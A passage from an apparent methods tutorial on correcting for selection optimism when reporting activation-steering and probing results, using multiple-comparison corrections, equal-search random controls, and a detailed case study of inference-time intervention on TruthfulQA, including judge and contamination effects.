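In the example, the p-value is about 0.02. The team can get the matching interval, which runs from 0.9 to 12.1, by resampling questions and recording the largest error at any layer each time.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied this kind of test to the 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B. The study scored each head by the rank correlation between how similarly demographic groups answer surveys and how similar their activations are. Robbani shuffled the survey's group labels 2,000 times, rescored every head each time, and recorded the highest score. The 95th percentile of these highest scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 across the six pairs of attributes studied, such as age and party. With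 the real labels, the best head for each pair scored higher than that pair's 95th percentile.

A second experiment, which replaced activations at each layer in turn, also shows why grouping matters. For race and political ideology, the 240 results came from only 12 pairs of groups. Treating the results as independent gave a corrected p-value of 0.0005, while reversing the signs of all results from a pair together gave 0.066. For layer 11, which Robbani had fixed before this sweep, the uncorrected p-value was 0.0020. A Bonferroni correction multiplies that by 32, giving 0.064, so the maximum-statistic test gained nothing over Bonferroni here, probably because the layers' errors were only weakly correlated.

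### Conditioning on the win, and the zoom correction

A conditional interval is based only on possible datasets in which layer 14 wins. Under the normal model, layer 14's score in those datasets follows a normal distribution cut off at the point where another layer would overtake it. The standard calculation also holds fixed the part of the other layers' scores that is unrelated to layer 14's. For the 400 questions, this gives an interval from 1.6 to 10.8, the shortest so far. But if layer 15 had got one more question right, the interval would run from −1.3 to 10.8. If the layers' errors were independent and layer 14 kept its original two-question lead, the interval would run from about −30 to 9.9.

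Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed a more stable alternative, the zoom correction. Strictly, it is not a conditional method. Like Bonferroni, it starts from errors in all the candidates' scores, but it nearly ignores candidates too far behind to have had a realistic chance of winning. If candidate $j$ is truly $\Delta_j$ worse than the best and its score has error $\xi_j$, the half-width $r$ is the 95th percentile of

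$$\max_j\; |\xi_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\left\{|\xi_j| > \Delta_j/2\right\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so an error counts only if it exceeds half the candidate's true deficit. The team doesn't know the true deficits, so the method tries each possible value for the winner's true score and assumes the smallest deficits that fit the data. If the correlations are unknown, the lower end of the interval is $r$ below the winner's score, where $r$ solves

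$$0.05 = \sum_{j=1}^{m} S\left(\max\left\{r,\; \frac{\hat\Delta_j - r}{3}\right\}\right)$$

Here $\hat\Delta_j$ is the measured gap between candidate $j$ and the winner, and $S(x)$ is the chance that one score is off by more than $x$. Candidates that scored close to the winner each add about $S(r)$ to the sum, as in a Bonferroni correction, while those that scored far below it add almost nothing.

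In the example, all 32 layers are within three points of the winner, so the zoom correction gives the same interval as Bonferroni if the team doesn't know the correlations, and the same interval as the maximum statistic if it does. If steering had broken the text at 20 of the layers, with a loss of 35 points at each, the zoom correction would allow for only the 12 serious candidates. Its interval without known correlations would run from 0.2 to 12.8, while Bonferroni's would still include zero.

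| Method, original 400 questions | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (invalid) | 6.5 | 2.2 to 10.8 |
| Half to choose, half to test | 5.5 | −0.7 to 11.7 |
| Bonferroni, or zoom with unknown correlations | 6.5 | −0.5 to 13.5 |
| Maximum statistic, or zoom with known correlations | 6.5 | 0.9 to 12.1 |
| Conditional on layer 14 winning | 6.5 | 1.6 to 10.8 |

Some of the valid intervals include zero and others don't, so the team has to pick its method before seeing the intervals. The 6.5 is still inflated, because the corrections widen the interval around it but don't change the estimate.

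Splitting the data evenly widens the interval's half-width to 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, original standard errors. The zoom correction gives a shorter interval when at most eight candidates are competitive, even if nothing is known about their correlations. If the correlation is 0.9, its interval is still shorter with more than 200 competitive candidates. It also lets the team use all its data to choose the winner. In simulations, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that splitting led to noticeably worse winners (*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*).

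Splitting is better when nobody can list the candidates. According to *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), splitting stays valid even if the choice came from informal exploration, such as reading failed answers and rewriting a prompt. It also supports a claim about layer 14 in particular. The zoom correction guarantees 95% coverage across all repeated searches, but not among those that layer 14 wins. Bakshi and colleagues show a case where its coverage fails in this way. If the team can write 400 new questions, it has little reason to use any of these corrections, because it can choose on the old questions and test on the new ones, with a half-width of 4.3 points.

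### Giving the control the same search

These methods compare a winner with the unsteered model. They do not test whether the same search would have found an equally good result with a meaningless vector. Many papers test this with one random vector at the winning setting, which is a weak control if the scores come from the selection data. The comparison favours the real vector because it was tried at more settings, the same problem as comparing a tuned method with a single untuned instruction. If neither vector had any effect, the real one would still lead by 1.4 points on average in the example, or by 4.6 if the layers' errors were independent.

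A single random vector may not be neutral. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories towards social events, and a random direction lowered the rate of those events by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The steered results differed enough from the random ones for the conclusion to hold, but another random direction might have raised the rate.

An equal-search control puts the meaningless version through every step:

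1. Replace the real vector with a random direction of the same length at each layer, or shuffle the labels and compute the vectors again, or use a network with random weights.
2. Run the complete search, with the same layers, strengths, limits on side effects and tie-breaking rules.
3. Keep only the best result.
4. Repeat with new random draws. The best results form the null distribution, and the p-value is $(1 + b)/(B + 1)$ as before.

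The smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 repeats and 0.01 with 99. The repeats take little compute for probes, but 99 repeats of a 32-layer steering sweep take 3,168 runs.

Every repeat must include the search. Alve compared this with a common shortcut, which picks the winning model on the real labels and then shuffles the labels for that model alone. With eight candidate models and no real effect, the shortcut gave false positives in 6 of 25 simulated studies, while repeating the search gave one. The sample is small, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) took a similar shortcut to save computing time, keeping the regularisation strength chosen with the true labels. By contrast, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeated its search in every null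 run, with the same shortlist sizes, search budget and stopping rule.

Once a setting is fixed, it is fair to compare it on held-out data with controls run only at that setting. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) made this comparison at 109 settings. The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while three kinds of control had gains near zero. The study drew only 20 directions per control, so it is right to treat the comparison as descriptive.

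*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a control using a random direction with the typical geometry of the activations tests whether any such direction would move the output, while a control using shuffled labels tests whether the fitting procedure alone would produce the effect. Searching through random directions of matched length doesn't yield a much stronger one. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) proves that the gain from taking the best of $N$ random draws grows in proportion to $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, whatever the number of dimensions. But the proof fixes the noise per dimension, so the vectors get longer in larger models. At a fixed length and 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given useful one.

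### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested thousands of voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result with a language model in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to an untrained BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

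Unlike the salmon result, the probe's accuracy may reflect real information. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. Its accuracy would hold up on new sentences and survive a correction for multiple comparisons, but it would be wrong to attribute that accuracy to something the model had learned.

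Méloux and colleagues therefore propose an untrained network as the null hypothesis. The researcher randomises the weights many times, applies the whole interpretability method to each random network, and counts how often the method does at least as well as it did on the trained network. They tried this with 20 random networks per task. For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

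Twenty random networks are too few to say much about individual layers. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 0.05 level only if the trained model beats all 20 networks. To pass after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, it would need to beat at least 239. The negative result for sentiment is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing, especially since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

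Correcting for multiple comparisons solved the problem in the salmon study, but Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a deeper problem, which is that many of its questions are non-identifiable. This means that several incompatible explanations fit all the available observations equally well. For example, if a model has redundant routes to the right answer, circuits that contain different routes can all pass the usual tests. More prompts or a stricter significance threshold won't distinguish between them.

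This argument is convincing for claims about mechanisms, though Méloux and colleagues describe identifiability as only an analogy until researchers state their questions as formal estimation problems. The argument doesn't undermine claims about a model's average performance on a defined task or the average effect of a fully specified intervention, both of which they consider identifiable. The gain from steering at layer 14 is one such effect.

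### Size, specificity and mechanism

A small effect can have a small p-value. With 40,000 questions, a gain of half a percentage point would be significant if steering changed 20% of answers. In Robbani's study, the best head for race and religion passed the maximum-statistic test with p = 0.0155. Its correlation of 0.45 fell to between 0.21 and 0.32 when Robbani chose the head on some prompts or groups and scored it on others. For age and party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6.

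Beating random vectors also doesn't show that a vector is specific to the intended concept. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared an anti-sycophancy vector in a Qwen model with 320 directions of each of three kinds, all adjusted to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The anti-sycophancy vector raised the score by 4.23.

| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Number that beat the real vector |
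|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of the activations | 3.84 | 0 |
| Real contrastive pairs, each with a random sign | 4.12 | 4 |

The real vector passed the first two comparisons at the 1% level after correction but failed the third. All four directions that beat it had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Giving the pairs random signs often leaves much of the original direction intact, because the pairs' differences lie largely along one line, and adding more pairs doesn't reliably fix this. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely the control directions resemble the real one. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether the vector failed because it is unspecific or because the control was partly a copy of it.

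Claims about mechanism need a different kind of evidence. Robbani found one head, in layer 11, whose activations matched the survey's structure for all six pairs of attributes. Replacing that head's activations never moved the model's answers significantly in the right direction. For race and religion, it moved them the wrong way on average and did worse than replacing the activations of random heads in all 12 pairs of groups. The head contains information about the survey's structure, but there is no evidence that the model uses it to answer.

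Even a successful intervention can mislead. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment in which changing the apparently correct direction had the expected effect, but so did changing a direction orthogonal to it. They argue that papers should state the assumptions that connect a measured effect to a mechanism, such as the assumption that an intervention doesn't activate a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they read had a section that did this. They report the same for another 30, but they coded those from titles, abstracts and publication details, which were very unlikely to reveal such a section.

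## Judging a published gain, with truthfulness interventions as the case

Readers usually can't rerun a published paper's search or add controls, but the methods section often shows which data were used to choose each setting. That is enough to estimate how much luck could have added to the reported gain. Inference-time intervention (ITI) is a good test case because its original gain was very large, while later papers report anything from a large gain to a large loss.

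### The method and its benchmark

Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues introduced ITI in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make a model's answers more truthful without retraining it. They trained a probe on every attention head to tell true answers from false ones, and kept the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted the output $z_h$ of each chosen head:

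$$z_h \leftarrow z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is a unit vector that points from false answers towards true ones, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, so $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations. ITI raised the score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

The score comes from *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built from 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what colour the sun is when viewed from space. They filtered 437 of the questions to be hard for GPT-3. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, and people on 94%.

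"I have no comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so researchers also score whether answers are informative. The 65.1% is the truthful percentage multiplied by the informative percentage. Truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%, only slightly above the combined score, so Alpaca did not get its higher score by refusing to answer.

### What the cross-validation covered

Li and colleagues split the questions into two halves. They used one half to train the probes, choose the heads and compute the directions, scored the steered model on the other half, and then swapped the halves. This two-fold cross-validation did not cover every setting:

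| Choice | What decided it | Separate from the test questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads | Probe accuracy in the training half | Yes |
| Direction for each head | Activations from the training half | Yes |
| $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$ | Tuning LLaMA-7B on 81 questions | Not stated |
| Type of direction | Cross-validation scores | No |

In ITI's public code (likenneth's *honest_llama*), the user sets one value of $K$ and one of $\alpha$, and the two-fold script uses them for both folds.

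The gaps in this protection probably had little effect. Suppose all 81 tuning questions were also test questions, and the team tried 100 equally good settings whose scores varied independently by chance. With success rates near 50%, the best-scoring setting would score about 14 points too high on those 81 questions. They make up a tenth of the benchmark, so the overall score would be about 1.4 points too high, even if the full excess carried over from LLaMA-7B to Alpaca. Picking the best of four equally good types of direction on all 817 questions would add at most 1.8 points. Together, these effects would account for about 3 points of the reported 32.6-point gain.

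Li and colleagues also searched separately for the best strength for random directions, which made the control fairer than reusing ITI's strength would have. On LLaMA-7B, however, putting a few example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than ITI alone. The 2023 paper is therefore good evidence that ITI improved these models on TruthfulQA, but not that it was the best way to do so.

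The benchmark also has a weakness that splitting it in half can't reveal. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-choice version, which *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* recommends partly because it makes the odd one out harder to pick, but some cues remain. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of true answers in the two-choice version open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

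A truth probe could therefore work partly by detecting negation, and steering along its direction could make a model more likely to deny things. Denials would often be correct on questions built around misconceptions, in both halves of the data. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) includes answer pairs with the styles swapped, so that the false answer has the negations and hedging. Testing a steered model on questions whose true answer is a plain "yes" would be a similar check.

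### The controlled study of 2026

Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested 15 methods across five models and three benchmarks. Most were token-level methods, which change how the model chooses each token. Others asked the model to reason first or criticise its own answer. Sun gave particular attention to an adapter, a small trained network that adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens. Its measured effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct depended on the test:

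| Adapter's training data | Test questions | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapped with 27% of TruthfulQA | Not stated | +7.5 |
| A different dataset | 100 | +1.0 |
| A different dataset | 817 | −2.0 |

The last result has a 95% interval from −4.9 to 1.1, so the adapter may have done no harm. Sun reports that no token-level method improved significantly on all 817 questions. However, the full-benchmark results cover only two such methods, the adapter and a change in sampling temperature, and do not include ITI.

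Sun tested ITI on 100 questions with a new implementation because the official code supposedly did not support Llama-3, although *honest_llama* announced a replication on Llama-3 models in August 2024. The best of Sun's three steering strengths scored 56%, compared with 59% for the unsteered model, a loss of 3 points that the table lists as 2. If steering changed 20% of the outcomes, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −12 to 6 points.

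Sun tested intervention strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, while the 2023 paper used 15 to 20. If Sun scaled the directions the same way, even the strongest intervention was much weaker than the original. This test does not refute the 2023 result, because it used too few questions and a different model, implementation, judge and range of strengths. Sun does not claim that it does, and accepts that token-level methods produced real gains on older models.

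The fall from +7.5 to −2.0 also doesn't measure selection optimism, because none of Sun's six controls separates the data used to choose a setting from the data used to score it. Sun reported the best of several settings for ITI and another token-level method, which favours those methods and so can't explain why they did badly.

### How much contamination explains

Sun attributes most of the adapter's lost gain to contamination of its training data with test questions. But for the same 27% overlap, the paper reports a gain of 7.5 points in the text and a loss of 1.5 points in a table, without explaining the difference. It also draws opposite conclusions from the two results, that overlap inflates gains and that more overlap hurts.

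Contamination may explain most of the fall from +7.5 to −2.0 or almost none of it. The table can't show which, because its scores span only 3 points. They come in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 test questions. At the adapter's usual rate of changed answers, a difference on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points.

A model may also have seen the benchmark during its original training. To measure the effect, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (*Benchmark Inflation*, 2024) wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA's Misconceptions category and tested twenty models on the old and new questions. GPT-4 scored 11.1 points higher on the old questions, and Mistral 7B scored 8.5 points higher. The largest gap for any model was 16 points.

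The 16-point gap is the largest of twenty, so it is probably somewhat inflated. The check that both sets were equally hard was also imprecise, with an uncertainty of 8 points for one of the three older models. Still, gaps above 10 points in several models are hard to explain by a difference in difficulty alone. This kind of contamination affects the model with or without steering, so much of its effect cancels out when the gain is measured, but it leaves fewer wrong answers for an intervention to correct.

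### Different judges, different gains

Li and colleagues scored answers with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human ratings. In the *TruthfulQA* paper, the truthfulness judge's ratings matched human ratings for 90% to 96% of answers from models it had not been trained on. If the judge was at least 90% accurate on Alpaca's answers both with and without ITI, its errors could have shifted each truthfulness score by at most 10 points. They could then account for at most 20 points of the 33.9-point rise in truthfulness, so at least 13.9 points would be real.

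Those judges are no longer available, so later papers use others. *TruthFlow* (2025) used GPT-4. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, used gpt-5-mini, and *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used GPT-5.1. The last two both applied ITI to Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Source | Truthful without ITI | Truthful with ITI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 33.3% | 54.6% | 21.3 |
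| *The Truth Stays in the Family* | 56.4% | 57.6% | 1.2 |

The prompts and test questions may also have differed, so the judge doesn't necessarily account for the whole gap. But the two papers' scores for the same unmodified model differ by 23 points, so comparing ITI's gain in one paper with a new method's gain in the other would be meaningless.

Sun's comparison isolates the judge better, because different judges scored the same method on the same model:

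| Judge | Ordinary answers | With adapter | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default prompt | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, rubric prompt | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Qwen-235B | 70% | 49% | −21 |

The adapter's measured effect differs by 18 points between the last two rows. Changing only the Llama judge's prompt raised the score for ordinary answers by 24 points, although the text reports a 7-point effect from rewording. Sun gives no human ratings of these answers, so we can't tell which judge is most accurate.

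Human labels on a sample of answers can correct a judge's score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two error measures: sensitivity $q_1$, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity $q_0$, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

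If the judge has the same error rates on steered and unsteered answers, it understates the gain. When it accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, a true gain of 10 points appears as 8. The greater risk is that steering changes the style of the answers and, with it, the judge's error rates. Suppose both versions of a model are right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers. If it rejects 90% of wrong unsteered answers but only 80% of wrong steered ones, the scores will be 61% and 65%, a 4-point gain that comes entirely from the change in the judge's error rate.

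Researchers should label steered and unsteered answers separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that using one set of error rates for several models requires justification. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

### Results from 100 or 200 questions

Small test sets make much of Sun's evidence hard to interpret. Sun says the study could reliably detect effects of 4.8 points, but gives this figure for both 817 and 200 questions. The adapter changed the outcome on 160 of the 817 questions. At that rate, the smallest gain a test can detect with 80% power is about 4.3 points on 817 questions and 8.8 on 200. The smaller tests could easily miss a useful gain of 5 points.

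Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer raised the score by 12.0 points on 100 questions, 12.5 on 200 and 3.1 on all 817. In the full test, 68 answers improved and 43 got worse, a net gain of 25 questions, which is the same as the net gain in the 200-question test. If those 200 were part of the 817 and nothing else had changed, the other 617 would show no net gain. Chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split, so the prompt, the judge or something else probably changed between the tests.

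Sun mainly recommends chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons before it answers. Llama's 12-point gain on TruthfulQA with this method comes from the same 200-question comparison, so it needs a test on the full benchmark. Other evidence also supports the recommendation, since the same model gained 19.4 and 5.6 points on the other two benchmarks.

Small sets are common in steering research. Hundia and colleagues note that their small test sets match the sizes used in earlier work. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) recommends 50 to 100 validation samples when computing is limited, and found that settings chosen on so few samples did about as well as those from a full search. A set that small can be enough for choosing a setting, but it is too small for measuring the final score.

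### ITI on newer models

Alpaca started at 32.5%, but Sun's unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 61% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 76%, so Qwen could not have gained 32.6 points. Zhan and colleagues provide better evidence than Sun about ITI on models newer than Alpaca. They used 326 questions for training, 82 for validation and 409 for testing. The table shows how often each model gave the best answer the highest probability. In the last column, they used the same kind of steering vector but chose the heads with their own method, REAL, and adjusted each head's strength.

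| Model | Unsteered | ITI | ITI vectors with REAL's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.5% | 27.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.9% | 32.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.4% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 30.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.4% |

ITI helped the three models with the lowest starting scores and badly damaged both Qwen models. The small losses on the other two could be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails on the newer models because groups of heads in these models share some computations. The last column suggests that these models still respond to this kind of steering, but that ITI chose unsuitable heads or strengths. In Qwen3-8B, hundreds of heads also tied on probe accuracy, which made it a poor way to choose among them.

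Zhan and colleagues also show how much higher their main results would have been if they had reported the best setting. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, REAL scored 37.0% at the strength they reported and 42.8% at the best of seven strengths, a difference of 5.8 points. ITI's score would have risen by 2.4 points, from 32.8% to 35.2%. Some of that difference may be real improvement.

### A checklist for reviewers

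Sun's checklist covers overlap with the training data, multiple judges, simple baselines, answer length, confidence intervals and random seeds. It doesn't ask how many settings the researchers tried or which data they used to choose among them. A reviewer can cover both by going through a paper in this order:

1. **Identify the claim.** Note the model, the questions and the exact metric. ITI's headline "truthfulness" score, for example, also includes informativeness.
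2. **Count what the researchers tried.** Include abandoned versions, and make a rough guess if the paper gives no count.
3. **Find the data that decided each setting.** Make a table like the one for ITI, with one row per choice. "We used cross-validation" may be true of the heads but not the strength.
4. **Ask who saw the test set.** Look for test questions in the fitting data, and for people or programs that changed the method after seeing test scores or answers.
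5. **Check that the baseline had an equal search.** The comparison should include a prompt tuned on the same selection questions with the same number of tries.
6. **Check the judge.** Look for human labels on both steered and unsteered answers. If there are none, see whether a second judge gives a similar gain.
7. **Find out what the researchers confirmed.** The best evidence is one score for the chosen setting on untouched questions, with a paired interval. Without it, estimate the largest plausible optimism and subtract it from the gain. ITI's 2023 gain easily survives this, but a gain of 3 points from the best of ten settings on 100 questions probably would not.

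### A model reporting paragraph

Authors can answer most of these questions in one paragraph. Ye and colleagues do part of this when they describe their held-out check. The invented team could write the following, in which all the numbers are made up:

> We tested whether steering makes one 32-layer chat model admit ignorance more often on unanswerable questions. We computed the vectors from 200 contrastive pairs and scored 40 settings (eight layers and five strengths) on 180 selection questions. The best setting, layer 14 at strength 6, raised the rate of admitting ignorance from 40.0% to 57.8%. We also scored 40 instructions on the same questions and kept the best. We then ran the unsteered model, the steered model and the best instruction once on 620 unused confirmation questions. The rate was 41.0% without steering and 50.0% with it, a gain of 9.0 points (95% paired interval 5.4 to 12.6;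 96 answers improved and 40 got worse). The instruction reached 47.1%, so steering led by 2.9 points (−0.6 to 6.4). We put 19 random directions through the same steering search, and their largest gain on the selection questions was 6.1 points, compared with 17.8 for our vector (p = 0.05). We counted incoherent answers as failures. To check the judge, people labelled 200 answers from each model. The judge accepted 95% of the correct unsteered answers and rejected 92.5% of the wrong ones; for steered answers, the figures were 94% and 92%. Correcting for these errors gives a gain of 10.6 points (about 4 to 18). We did not test other models or other kinds of question.

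The abstract should give the 9.0-point gain, not the 17.8, and say that the test did not show a clear advantage over prompting.
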